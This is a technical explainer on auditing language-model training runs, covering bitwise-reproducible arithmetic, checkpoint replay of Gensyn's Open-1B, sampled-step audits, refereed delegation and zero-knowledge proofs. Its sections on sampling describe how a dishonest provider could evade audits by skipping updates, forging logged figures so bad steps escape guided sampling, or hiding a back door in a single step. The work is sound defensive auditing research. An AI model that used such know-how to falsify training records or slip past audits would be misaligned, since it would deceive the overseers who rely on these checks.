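The order in which a GPU adds numbers doesn't affect the result if it never has to round. Rhyner and colleagues found that 4-bit training often comes close to meeting this condition already. Their format has only eight sizes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), each positive or negative, and every block of 32 numbers shares a scale that is a power of two. All the products in a sum are therefore whole multiples of the same small unit. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million), so if the sizes of the products add up to less than 2²⁴ units, every partial sum is exact in any order.

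CertiSum quickly computes an upper limit for each sum. If the limit is low enough, CertiSum accepts the GPU's normal result. Otherwise it tries stricter checks or computes the sum again exactly. On web text, 99.2% of matrix multiplication results needed no more than the available 24 bits. Attention and most of the sums for adjusting the weights go straight to slower exact kernels, because the quick check rarely succeeds there.

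In brief tests of 200 steps with an 8-billion-weight model, AMD and NVIDIA GPUs produced identical weights and optimizer states. On AMD GPUs, the results also stayed the same when the researchers changed the number of GPUs and the division of work during the run. The method depends on the properties of 4-bit and similar formats. It was slower than ordinary 4-bit training, but with larger inputs it was at least as fast as 16-bit training. Xia and colleagues considered using whole numbers throughout training, but in their tests some values became too large or covered too wide a range.

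The table summarizes the measured costs. The baselines differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

| Remedy | Where it gives the same bits | Cost | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic kernels | Same type of GPU and same software | 13% to 77% more time per step | Standard 16-bit kernels |
| RepOps | Different types of GPU, one GPU per run | 67% to 374% more training time for a 1-billion-weight model | PyTorch with 32-bit numbers |
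| Rounding logs | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 20% to 40% more time for the trainer, 30% to 70% for the auditor, plus storage | Training without the method |
| Hawkeye | Ordinary processors, for matrix multiplication only | Nothing for the provider, 41 to 53 seconds per large multiplication for the auditor | None |
| CertiSum | AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, with different divisions of work | 12% to 61% more time per step with larger inputs | The same 4-bit training without exact sums |

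Apart from Hawkeye, all of these make the provider pay during training, whether or not anyone later audits the run.

### Batch-invariant kernels and reinforcement learning

A hosted model's output can vary with the number of requests that the hardware processes together in a batch. The server gives different requests to different cores when the batch is large, but when the batch is small it splits each request among more cores, which changes the order of additions.

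Deterministic kernels can still give different answers when the batch size changes. Rhyner and colleagues asked a model 32 questions one at a time and then in batches of four, using deterministic 16-bit kernels. Each setup gave the same answers when repeated, but 3 of the 32 answers differed between the two setups. A batch-invariant kernel does the arithmetic for each request in the same order regardless of the batch size. Such kernels can be slow. Rhyner and colleagues cite running times 1.6 to 2.1 times as long as normal for one early set.

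These kernels are also useful in reinforcement learning, where a language model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Usually one piece of software generates the answers and another does the training. If their kernels differ, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same words, and training proceeds as if the answers came from a slightly different model.

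vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how developers removed this difference between vLLM, a program for running language models, and the training program TorchTitan. They checked every kernel that the two programs use to compute the model's output and made them bitwise identical. In a test on math problems with a 1.7-billion-weight model, the two programs' probabilities matched exactly throughout. The model reached a higher score in fewer steps than with mismatched kernels, but the run took 2.4 times as long.

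Hu, Huang and colleagues describe a similar option for verl, an open-source reinforcement learning library, in *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*. It uses batch-invariant kernels, deterministic training operations, a fixed seed for each request, and a fixed assignment of requests to servers. If a second model scores the answers, it has to process them one at a time. Throughput typically falls by 10% to 30% without a scoring model and can fall much further with one. Hu and colleagues recommend the option only for debugging, regression tests and research. It doesn't work for agents that use tools over several turns, because the tools' running times vary between runs, which changes the order in which later requests arrive.

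An auditor of reinforcement learning can avoid this difficulty by replaying the training from recorded answers, as with the AI agents discussed earlier. But to check that the model wrote those answers, the auditor has to generate them again with the original seeds and get the same words, which in practice requires batch-invariant kernels.

### Finding the first difference between two runs

*OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), describes a tool that finds the first tensor (an array of numbers) at which two training runs differ. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses it to debug training.

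To use OpGuard, engineers start a suspect run and a reference run from the same checkpoint. They fix the seeds, the data order, the choice of kernels and the order in which GPUs combine their results. OpGuard finds operations that both runs have in common, such as an attention block, and computes a short fingerprint of the tensors going in and out of each one. It then compares the two lists of fingerprints in order and reports the first mismatch. OpGuard computes each fingerprint by combining the tensor's bits with XOR, which is fast and works well for accidental errors. An auditor who suspects the provider would want a cryptographic hash instead, because an attacker can choose two changes that cancel in an XOR.

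In one run with about a thousand GPUs, an alert went off after more than 3,000 steps, and experts searched for the cause for five days without finding it. With OpGuard, the engineers found it in about 15 minutes. A timing bug that had been in a PyTorch kernel for seven years was occasionally corrupting a few rows of the model's table of token representations. When the two runs being compared first diverged, their losses differed by only 0.00001.

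Zhou and colleagues report on 20 failures at ByteDance. For the 11 with good records, finding the cause by hand took between four hours and 14 days. The engineers estimated that it would take 5 to 30 minutes with OpGuard, counting the time to examine the results but not to repeat the runs. When the researchers removed the determinism controls and ignored differences of up to 0.001, OpGuard located only 7 of the 20 faults exactly. In its usual debugging mode, OpGuard made training 25% to 44% slower.

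A lighter mode, which slows training by about 1%, checks for hardware that silently gives wrong results. It found 21 faulty machines at ByteDance, all of which had passed the manufacturers' health checks. Such a machine can make an honest provider fail an audit, because a replay on working hardware will produce different weights even if the provider used the declared data, code and settings. Repeating the error may require the same faulty machine. In one case, a failure on 1,024 machines disappeared when engineers repeated the run on 512, because the faulty machine wasn't among them.

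## Replaying a language model's whole training run

Once both sides do the same arithmetic, an auditor can repeat a single training step exactly. Replaying the whole run also requires a complete saved state to start from and the same data in the same order at every step. Developers who don't plan for this may be unable to repeat even their own runs. The developers of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, wanted more checkpoints from early in its training, so they loaded the original starting checkpoint and trained again for 37,000 steps. *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* reports that the new checkpoints aren't identical to those from the original run because training is nondeterministic.

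### What a training checkpoint has to contain

The weights are often the smaller part of a checkpoint. Most developers train language models with a variant of Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. A gradient measures how the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a study of checkpointing for large models, reports that this optimizer state takes up most of a checkpoint and that training can't restart properly without it.

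An exact replay from a checkpoint needs the optimizer's running averages as well as the model's weights. For example, a simplified optimizer might update one weight, which starts at 1, using one average of recent gradients, which starts at 0.5. At each step, it multiplies the average by 0.9, adds a tenth of the new gradient, and then subtracts a tenth of the new average from the weight. If the next gradient is 0, the average becomes 0.45 and the weight falls to 0.955. If the checkpoint doesn't include the average, the replay starts it at 0 and the weight stays at 1, so the result is wrong after one step even though the starting weight, data and code were correct.

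Other omissions cause different errors:

| Missing from the checkpoint | What goes wrong in the replay |
|---|---|
| Step counter | Adam scales its averages up in the first steps, so a counter that restarts at 0 changes the size of the updates |
| Position in the learning-rate schedule | Every update is too large or too small |
| State of the random number generators | Dropout switches off different parts of the network, and the program may shuffle the data differently |
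| Position in the data | The replay repeats or skips examples |
| Loss scale | Some low-precision runs multiply the loss by a changing factor to keep small gradients from rounding to zero, and the wrong factor can make the program skip different updates |

*CropCop* (2026) describes a small model for recognizing plant diseases. Its developers trained it on a service with time limits, so they had to stop and resume training. Their checkpoints held everything in the table, along with a fingerprint of the configuration. They saved only between optimizer updates, and wrote each checkpoint to a temporary file before replacing the old one, so they could never mistake a half-written file for a valid state. They wanted to prevent an interrupted session from "silently becoming a different experiment".

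Restoring all this still doesn't guarantee identical bits. *SOLAR* (2026) describes a program that learns to set the learning rate during training. In one test, the researchers multiplied the rate by eight and then went back to a checkpoint. The restored run processed the same examples as the reference run and stayed within 3 × 10⁻⁷ of it, which is close enough to continue training, but a hash comparison would fail. The researchers chose not to restore the rate-setting program, so that it would keep what it had learned from the failure. An auditor of such a run would need a record of the rollback and of that program's state.

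### One data stream for any number of GPUs

In September 2026, the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. Its developers designed the whole training run for replay. Donaghy and colleagues had fixed the arithmetic with their RepOps library, but they also had to fix the order of the data. Ordinary data loaders give each GPU its own random number generator and its own share of the files, so a run on 48 GPUs processes the examples in a different order from a run on one.

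Open-1B's data instead form a single sequence that depends only on the training seed and the lists of files. One random number generator chooses which source, such as web pages or code, supplies the next document. Others set the order of the files within each source and of the documents within each file. The program joins the documents, cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens, and only then divides the windows among the GPUs. With 48 GPUs, numbered from 0, window 60 goes to GPU 12, since 60 divided by 48 leaves a remainder of 12. With eight GPUs, it would go to GPU 4 but contain the same tokens.

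The saved position in this stream includes the number of documents used from each source, the state of the generator that chooses between sources, and any tokens left over from the last cut. The leftover tokens are easy to forget, but if a checkpoint omitted 1,500 of them, every later window would start 1,500 tokens too late and no later step would match the original run.

### How one device repeats a step by 48 GPUs

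Gensyn trained Open-1B on six servers with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs each. For most of the run, each GPU computed gradients for six small batches per step, and the cluster averaged the gradients from all 48 GPUs. Standard communication software chooses the order in which to add the gradients based on the number of GPUs and the layout of the network. When Donaghy and colleagues added the same numbers on a single device, the two results agreed to about one part in 100 billion but were not bit-for-bit identical.

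They therefore wrote their own communication routines with a fixed order. To check a step, an auditor's computer does the following:

1. It loads the latest checkpoint before the step and replays any steps in between.
2. It rebuilds the step's windows from the data stream.
3. It computes the gradients for GPU 0's small batches one after another and adds them up, then does the same for GPU 1 and so on.
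4. It adds the totals of the eight GPUs in each server in numerical order.
5. It combines the six servers' totals in pairs, as the cluster did: ((0 + 1) + (2 + 3)) + (4 + 5).
6. It updates the weights and the optimizer's averages, hashes the result and compares the hash with the published one.

The hash covers the step's data and gradients as well as the weights and optimizer state. CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs can round differently when dividing by 6 to take an average, so both the cluster and the auditor multiply by a stored value of 1/6 instead.

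Gensyn's audit software runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors. It saves memory by working through the 48 shares in turn and moving partial sums to disk. It still needs the number of servers and GPUs in the cluster, because a different grouping would change the rounding.

### What the run cost

The run went through 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. It took 29.5 days, 27.8 of them spent training, and used only about 5% of the GPUs' peak computing speed. The table compares Open-1B's speed, in thousands of tokens per second, with that of the same design in ordinary PyTorch with 16-bit numbers.

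| Servers | PyTorch | Open-1B without hashing | Open-1B with hashing | Slowdown without / with hashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 42.1 | 40.0 | 6.8 / 7.2 |
| 2 | 534 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 6.5 / 7.1 |
| 4 | 923 | 159.7 | 132.7 | 5.8 / 7.0 |
| 6 | 1,136 | 217.5 | 169.4 | 5.2 / 6.7 |

At PyTorch's measured speed, the same six servers would have finished in about four days. Without hashing, the speed gap with PyTorch narrows as servers are added, mainly because the limited network bandwidth between them slowed PyTorch more. Hashing took about 6 seconds per step, or 21% of the time on six servers, because the program first copied the state out of the GPUs. Gensyn plans to hash on the GPUs, which should remove most of this delay.

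Reproducibility also lowered the model's quality. RepOps was at least 1.6 times slower with 16-bit numbers, so Gensyn did most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers, and the loss ended about 0.2 higher than in a 16-bit PyTorch run. The slowdown also limited how much data Gensyn could use. OLMo 2 1B was trained on ten times as many tokens as Open-1B and averages 31.9 on a set of standard tests, compared with 25.4 for Open-1B.

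### Auditable and audited

The run's final hash proves that the model was trained as declared only once people have replayed every step that leads to it. Donaghy and colleagues therefore overstate what the hash shows when they write that it "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared".

Replaying the whole run on one machine is impractical. At the speed measured on one server, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and 2.4 years for the run. To let many auditors divide the work, Gensyn published a checkpoint every 100 steps, which splits the run into 810 stretches that different people can check at the same time. With an H100 each, 810 auditors could finish in about two days. The end of each stretch has to match the start of the next, and the first has to begin with the random weights that the declared seed produces. If all the stretches pass,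 nobody has to trust Gensyn's checkpoints.

Donaghy and colleagues don't report how many steps outsiders have checked, and no one else appears to have published a count by early December 2026. The run stopped several times and restarted from an earlier checkpoint each time, so Gensyn repeated some steps itself and compared their hashes with the originals. This is good evidence that the cluster was deterministic, but it isn't an independent audit. Anyone can audit Open-1B, but there is no public evidence that anyone has audited it in full. Checking a random sample of steps could still catch widespread cheating, but it could miss a hidden change that a provider made in a single step.

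RepOps is proprietary, so everyone who checks Open-1B with Gensyn's software relies on the same library, and a fault in it could affect the original run and every replay in the same way. The rebuilders who all used Thompson's corrupted compiler had the same weakness. Replaying the run with a second library that follows the same rules would be a better check.

Auditors will also need the old versions of the library. Gensyn's tool for reproducing model outputs also uses RepOps, and Gensyn warns that a change to one kernel may prevent some older results from verifying with the current release. It advises users to check those results with the old version.

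### Chains of model updates

Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining, the first stage of training. They may fine-tune it, apply reinforcement learning, merge it with another model by averaging their weights, and quantize it by storing its weights in fewer bits. To make this sequence of updates checkable, the record of each step should contain the hash of the model it started from (the parent) and the hash of the model it produced.

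| Update | What else the record needs |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The data in order, the settings and seeds, and whether the optimizer's averages carry over or start at zero |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's answers, their scores, and the order in which training used them |
| Merging | The hashes of all the parents, the share of each, and the order of the additions |
| Quantization | The number format, the rounding rule, and any data used to choose the scale |
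| Removing training data | The removed examples, a checkpoint from before their first use, and the rule for filling the gaps |

If the provider secretly fine-tunes the model between two declared updates, replaying the second update from its declared parent will normally produce different weights, so the check will fail. Merging and quantization take little compute to replay because they involve no training. But different parents can give the same quantized model. For example, weights of 0.26 and 0.31 both become 0.3 when rounded to one decimal place. A match therefore confirms the quantized model but not the parent, which matters if the provider also serves the parent or trains it further. Some quantizers round up or down at random, and for these the record must include what the auditor needs to reproduce the random choices.

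*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) gives an example of such a record for fine-tuning. Its software identifies the parent model by an exact revision instead of a name that could later point to something else. It stores hashes of the prepared data, the training plan, the log, and the final weights and optimizer state, and it stops if any of the fixed inputs has changed. As with any log, the auditor needs a copy of these hashes that the operator can't replace.

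### Training on sampled answers and tool results

In reinforcement learning, the model produces part of its own training data, and its weights change as it does so. An auditor who wants to replay only the weight updates needs the exact tokens of each answer, its score, any probabilities that the training program saved with it, and the batch that it went into. To check where the answers came from, the auditor also needs:

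- the hash of the weights that produced each answer, since different answers may come from different steps
- the prompt, the sampling settings and the random seed
- the hash of any model that scored the answers
- every request to a tool and the exact result that the model received.

Tool results need recording even when the tool is an ordinary program. A web search can return different pages during the replay. A program with a ten-second limit may take 9.9 seconds in the original run and 10.1 in the replay, so the model receives an error instead of an answer.

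The training software can also depart from the settings and keep running. Hu and colleagues describe a deterministic mode for the training library verl in which the program prints a warning and continues when a GPU operation has no deterministic version. An auditor should therefore ask for the warnings as well as the settings.

### Removing training data by replay

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model, such as when someone asks a company to erase their data. X does this by going back to a checkpoint from before the model was first trained on the examples and replaying the rest of the log without them.

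The log has a 32-byte entry for each small batch, containing its random seed, learning rate, step number and a short tag for checking which examples were in the batch. A separate file lists the examples in order. During the replay, a dummy example with zero weight replaces each removed example, so the remaining examples stay in their original batches. If a whole optimizer step has no examples left, the software skips the update, because the optimizer's averages could still move the weights, as they did in the earlier case where the gradient was 0.

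X tested this on fine-tuning runs of three models with up to 2.8 billion weights. In each test, he compared the replay with a separate run that gave the removed examples zero weight but kept them in storage. All model weights and optimizer states matched, though the two runs shared most of their code, so the comparison wouldn't reveal a bug in the shared part. When he instead packed the remaining examples into new batches, the model weights differed. Both results are valid, so a provider who promises exact deletion has to specify which one it means.

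The logs were small, and for the largest model the entries and the list of examples took up 4 MB, compared with 11 GB for one checkpoint. The problem was computing time. Removing a random 5% of the examples took 3,136 seconds, almost as long as the original run's 3,183, because the first removed example came near the start. If m removed examples are spread at random through a single pass over the data, the replay has to cover on average about m/(m + 1) of the run, which is half the run for one example and 95% for 20.

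*Form and Function* (2026) studies a method that uses less compute by replaying only a recent window of data and rebuilding the optimizer state from that window. This can come close to exact removal if all the deleted data lie within the window. The method performed best among the practical methods in 40 of 108 test configurations.

Exact deletion also doesn't show that a model has forgotten anything. X removed 400 of 4,000 questions about invented authors, and the model scored almost the same on those 400 as before. He hadn't tested the model before fine-tuning, so we can't tell from the scores how much it had learned from them.

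Deletion is harder in a chain of updates, because the provider has to repeat every later update on the new weights. If one of those updates used reinforcement learning, replaying the old answers could bring the deleted information back, because the model that generated them was trained on it. The provider would have to generate new answers and couldn't check them against the old log.

### Frontier models

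X's exact results all come from single GPUs, and Open-1B is tiny by current standards. In September 2026 the open project Marin began training a model with 535 billion weights, 23 billion of them active per token, on 18 trillion tokens, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Computation grows roughly with the active weights times the tokens, so this run needs about 600 times as much as Open-1B's training did. At Open-1B's speed, one H100 would take about 1,500 years to replay it. A single checkpoint in Open-1B's number formats would be about 5 TB.

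A company racing to release its next model is unlikely to accept training that takes five to seven times as long. Deterministic kernels slow training much less, but they require the auditor to use the same hardware as the provider. For a frontier model, the auditor would probably have to borrow part of the provider's cluster.

Secrecy is the larger obstacle. Even companies that publish their models' weights usually don't release the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outsiders can replay their own fine-tuning of these models, but not the original training.

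When the weights are secret too, the auditor has to work inside the company or rely on a replay by its staff. The company could still commit to the training state after each step without revealing it, but someone would eventually have to see the data and repeat the steps.

OpenAI will let outside groups assess its models during training, but it named no partners and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). These tests can show how a model behaves partway through training, but not which updates caused that behavior. To identify those updates, the groups would need the checkpoints, the data, the training software and time on suitable hardware.

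## Checking sampled steps and settling disputes

Replaying an entire training run can take as much computation as the original run. An auditor without that much computing power can replay a random sample of the steps and accept some risk of missing a bad one. Alternatively, the client can have two parties do the same training. If their results differ, a referee with very little computing power can find out who is wrong by repeating a single operation.

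### Choosing the steps after the provider has committed

Sampling works only if the provider can't predict the sample. A provider who knew the auditor would check steps 20 and 70 could run those two properly and fake the rest. Proof-of-learning, an earlier scheme, made the choice fairly predictable. As Arun and colleagues describe it, the auditor replays the stretches where the weights changed most, on the assumption that honest training mostly makes small changes. Other researchers have since demonstrated practical attacks on the scheme.

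The provider also mustn't be able to change the records after learning which steps the auditor will check. ReplayAudit, which Xia and colleagues built for outsourced fine-tuning, therefore fixes the order of events:

1. Before training, the client and the provider agree on the base model, the data, the settings and the rule for choosing the sample, and publish hashes of them.
2. During training, the provider commits to a record of every step. The record includes hashes of the states before and after the step and of the data, a link to the previous record, the loss, and the size of the change to the weights. Every few steps, the provider also saves a full checkpoint.
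3. After the last step, the provider seals the run by publishing hashes that cover all the records, and the auditor acknowledges them.
4. Only then does the auditor obtain the random number that determines which steps to check.
5. The provider hands over the checkpoints and data for those steps, and the auditor replays them. If anything is missing, the provider fails the audit.

The design combines a random number from drand, a public source of randomness, with a hash of the sealed run. This protects the auditor only if the provider can't seal several versions of the run and keep the one with the most convenient sample. Xia and colleagues tested a version that used random numbers generated on their own machine. That is enough for an auditor's own purposes, but it doesn't prove to anyone else that the numbers were drawn after the run was sealed.

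### How many steps to sample

Suppose a run has N steps, k of them are bad, and the auditor picks s different steps at random. There are C(N, s) possible samples, where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from N. A sample misses every bad step if all s steps come from the N − k good ones, and there are C(N − k, s) such samples. The chance of picking at least one bad step is therefore

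P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

With 200 steps, 10 samples and one bad step, the fraction is 190/200, so P is 5%. The table shows how P changes with the number of bad steps.

| Bad steps among 200 | Chance that 10 samples include one | Samples needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 180 |
| 5 | 22.8% | 74 |
| 10 | 40.9% | 41 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 21 |

An auditor would have to sample almost 73,000 of Open-1B's 80,957 steps to have a 90% chance of picking the only bad one. If 1% of the steps were bad, about 230 samples would be enough, however long the run.

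A small chance of detection, P, may still deter a provider who faces a large penalty. Cheating is worthwhile on average only if (1 − P) times the gain is more than P times the penalty. When P is 5%, the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain, and when P is 22.8%, about 3.4 times is enough. Xia and colleagues point out that this requires an enforceable penalty, and they haven't tested one. A provider who wants to plant a back door might value it far more than any fine.

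### Replaying from the nearest checkpoint

To replay step 9, the auditor needs the state after step 8. If the provider saved a checkpoint every five steps, the auditor loads the one from step 5 and replays steps 6 to 9. This takes four steps instead of one, but it also checks steps 6, 7 and 8. The auditor would find a bad step 7 by sampling step 7, 8, 9 or 10. A bad step 10 is harder to find because it comes last in its interval, so the auditor can find it only by sampling step 10 itself.

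The formula gives the chance of exposing the provider when k is the number of steps whose replay crosses a bad step. If five bad steps lie in the middle of five different intervals, sampling any of three steps leads to each one, so k is 15. Ten samples from the 200 steps then have a 55% chance of including at least one of those 15. Xia and colleagues calculated the same 55% for a run with five skipped updates, compared with a 22.8% chance of sampling at least one of the bad steps directly.

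Steps after a bad one don't add to k if the provider carried them out correctly. For example, if the provider skips the update in step 35, an auditor who samples step 74 starts from the checkpoint at step 70. This checkpoint already contains the error, like the saved 99 in the password example, so the replay matches.

Xia and colleagues ran a small test of this with a fabricated step 7. An earlier version of their software, which didn't require a replay from the checkpoint, accepted forged evidence for steps 8 and 10. The later version replayed the run from step 5, including the fabricated step 7, and rejected both.

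Frequent checkpoints reduce the number of steps an auditor must replay, but they take time to write. The researchers estimate that for a 7-billion-weight model, writing a checkpoint every five steps takes about 1% of the training time, and an audit with ten samples requires replaying about 28 steps. With a checkpoint every 20 steps, the audit requires replaying about 86. These checkpoints are small because the provider uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Open-1B's public checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so checking each sampled step requires replaying about 50 steps on average, which takes half a day on a single H100.

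### A test with three planted faults

Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps, saving a checkpoint every five steps. They planted three faults: a false loss in the record for step 19, a false figure for the weight change in step 35, and a skipped update in step 51. After they sealed the run, the software picked ten steps, favoring those with unusual figures in their records, and replayed them in order.

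The first seven sampled steps passed. The record for step 35 gave the weight change as 0, but the replay gave about 0.085, so the software rejected the run and stopped. By then it had replayed 34 steps, some more than once, in 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training. The software never reached step 51, which was also in the sample, and step 19 wasn't sampled. When the researchers checked those two steps separately, the software rejected both.

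This shows that the procedure works from start to finish, but a single random draw isn't enough to estimate how often it would catch such faults. The software also requires identical bits, but the 2,100 exactly replayed steps mentioned earlier are good evidence that an honest provider with matching hardware and software would pass. Those steps came from three models, with 900 from the 7-billion-weight model, 900 from the 8-billion-weight model and 300 from the 14-billion-weight model.

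### Sampling unusual steps more often

The sealed records may help in choosing which steps to replay. ReplayAudit ranks the steps by how unusual their changes in weights and loss are. About 80% of the sample comes from the top 15% of this ranking, and the rest comes from all the steps not yet chosen. An unusual figure isn't proof of cheating, so a provider can fail only on the result of the replay.

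Whether the ranking helps depends on how the provider cheats. Xia and colleagues tried two kinds of cheating in 200-step runs with five bad steps each. When they multiplied the learning rate by four, three of the five bad steps ranked in the top 15% in every run, and a sample of 10 steps had a 64% chance of including at least one bad step. When they skipped updates instead, no bad step ranked in the top 15% in two of three runs, and the chance fell to 5%, below the 22.8% for a random sample.

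For each kind of cheating, the researchers then calculated how many samples would give at least a 90% chance of picking a bad step. They timed audits of that size on an honest 100-step run of a 1.5-billion-weight model.

| Cheating | Samples, random / guided | Median audit time, random / guided | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate multiplied by four in 5 steps | 37 / 12 | 265 s / 135 s | −49% |
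| Learning rate multiplied by four in 10 steps | 20 / 6 | 189 s / 63 s | −67% |
| Updates skipped in 5 steps | 37 / 46 | 265 s / 365 s | +38% |

The researchers set the number of samples using labels marking which steps were bad. A real auditor wouldn't know how many bad steps there were or how many were in the top 15%. The 49% and 67% savings are therefore what guided sampling can achieve in favorable conditions. An auditor who guesses wrong about the kind of cheating could get a slower or weaker audit.

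The provider also writes the figures used to rank the steps. When the researchers replaced the figures for the bad steps with ordinary-looking ones, none of those steps ranked in the top 15%. Guided sampling then needed 92 samples from 200 steps, compared with 74 for random sampling. The invented figures are false records, but the auditor will discover that only by replaying those steps.

Sampling may not save any computation on a run this short. The software replays each sampled step separately, and checking all 100 steps this way took 395 replayed steps. At that rate, checking a random sample of 37 takes about 146 replayed steps on average. Replaying the run once from beginning to end would take only 100 and would check every step. Sampling makes more sense for a long run in which the auditor checks only a small share of the steps.

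### Finding the first step where two providers disagree

Verde, a protocol by Arun and colleagues, uses refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed for ordinary programs. The client gives two providers the same starting weights, data and settings, and accepts the result if both return the same final hash. If the hashes differ, the providers go to a referee, who could be the client. The referee has to know the task but doesn't need a computer powerful enough to train the model.

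Both providers started from the same state and ended in different ones, so there must be a first step after which their states differ. They agree on the state before that step, so at least one of them computed the step incorrectly.

Suppose the run has 8,000 steps and the providers first disagree at step 3,127. Each has saved 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps.

1. Both providers send the referee the hashes of their checkpoints. The hashes agree up to step 2,800 and differ at step 3,200.
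2. Both go back to step 2,800, repeat the next 400 steps and send a hash every 20 steps. These agree up to step 3,120 and differ at step 3,140.
3. Both repeat those 20 steps and send a hash after each one. The hashes agree after step 3,126 and differ after step 3,127.

Each provider has repeated 420 steps, or 5.25% of the run, and the referee has only compared hashes. Srivastava and colleagues describe a similar search that halves the disputed stretch each time. Arun and colleagues send all the hashes for a stretch at once, which is faster than many rounds of messages because there are so few hashes. The providers could avoid repeating steps by hashing the state after every step of the original run, but hashing an 8-billion-weight model and its optimizer state took about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor, which would add up over thousands of steps.

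The more checkpoints a provider saves, the fewer steps it has to repeat. With N checkpoints at each level, it repeats at most 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … of the run, which is under 6% for N = 20 and about 1% for N = 100. For an 8-billion-weight model stored as 32-bit numbers, the weights alone take up 640 GB with 20 checkpoints and 3.2 TB with 100. Saving Adam's running averages as well about triples the storage.

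### Finding the operation that went wrong

The referee may be unable to repeat even one training step, since that requires the whole checkpoint and a suitable GPU. The providers therefore break the disputed step into operations, such as matrix multiplications, and list them in an agreed order. The list covers the calculation of the loss, the gradients and the optimizer's update. Each entry records the operation, the source of its inputs, and hashes of its inputs and outputs.

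The state hashes that the providers sent earlier are the roots of Merkle trees built from these lists, so neither provider can now switch to a different list. The referee looks for the first entry that differs and settles the dispute according to what is different:

- **The operation or the source of its inputs.** The referee checks the client's description of the model.
- **The value of an input.** If the input should come from the starting checkpoint, the referee asks for a Merkle proof that it was there. If it should come from an earlier operation, the referee looks up that operation's output, on which both providers agree.
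- **Only the output.** The referee gets the inputs from the providers and repeats the operation.

For example, a provider who secretly changed the weights at the start of step 3,127 would list an input that isn't in the agreed checkpoint. One who did the calculation correctly and then altered the result would list an output that the operation doesn't produce.

Arun and colleagues estimate that repeating one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. Even the largest multiplications in attention can be split into pieces that need only a few dozen megabytes of memory.

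Verde uses the RepOps library to prevent rounding disputes between honest providers with different GPUs. *TAO* (2025) describes a similar search that allows rounding differences up to a set limit.

### Why one provider has to be honest

If at least one provider is honest, the referee will accept the correct result, however many dishonest providers there are. If all of them are dishonest and give different results, the referee will accept one of the wrong results. If they agree on the same wrong result beforehand, there won't be a dispute. The client therefore needs providers who are unlikely to work together or share the same faults, so two companies that rent the same data center would be a poor choice.

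Refereed delegation reduces the referee's work, but someone else still has to repeat the whole run. This at least doubles the total computation. Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times that of an ordinary run, including the slower arithmetic of RepOps.

In Srivastava and colleagues' version, the client calls in an auditor only if it becomes suspicious, so most runs don't have to be repeated. The auditor repeats the training and has to show a judge the exact point where the provider went wrong, which protects honest providers from false accusations. A provider who refuses to supply a hash in time fails the audit.

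### What cryptographic proofs of training cost

Sampling and refereed delegation both require someone outside the provider to see the training data and the model. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The provider trains the model and produces a short file that lets anyone check that the result follows from the committed data and starting weights, without seeing either. Checking the file is usually quick, but producing it takes a lot of computation.

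The provider first rewrites the calculation as equations in whole numbers and commits to all the intermediate values. Matrix multiplications consist of long sums, and the provider can prove their totals with a method called sumcheck. Checking a sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds. In each round, the checker sends a random number, the provider answers, and the number of terms left halves, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. A provider who claims a false total could pass only by extreme luck with the random numbers. For functions such as exp, the provider instead proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

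Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), who built ReplayAudit, have also measured the computing resources such proofs need. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* explains that AI chips are fast with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to cover every intermediate value. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-weight model, these values take up about 2.9 TB in total, and the job fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the software processes one layer at a time. Training is also harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model because it runs for a long time, carries a state from step to step and often uses random numbers (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026).

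In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved individual LoRA steps on models with up to 13 billion weights. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) did the same and combined the proofs into one for the whole run. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) considered a proof of the full training process too computationally demanding for large language models, so in *zkLLMPoT* they designed a proof about the finished model instead. They also list results for Kaizen, a 2024 system that proves ordinary training steps. The table compares the reported times, which come from different hardware and settings.

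| Measured by | What the proof covers | Weights in the model | Time to produce | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen's developers | One full training step | 10 million | 882 s, plus 218 s for commitments | 0.13 s |
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step with one example | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 s, plus 156 to 554 s for commitments | 1.9 to 3.7 s |
| Xia and colleagues | One LoRA step with 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 327 s | 14% to 31% of the time to produce, across all their LoRA tests |
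| Akgül and colleagues | One LoRA step with 2,048 tokens | Not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 s | Under 0.2 s for the combined proof |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's loss on chosen texts | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 s, plus 138 to 206 s for commitments | Under 0.5 s |

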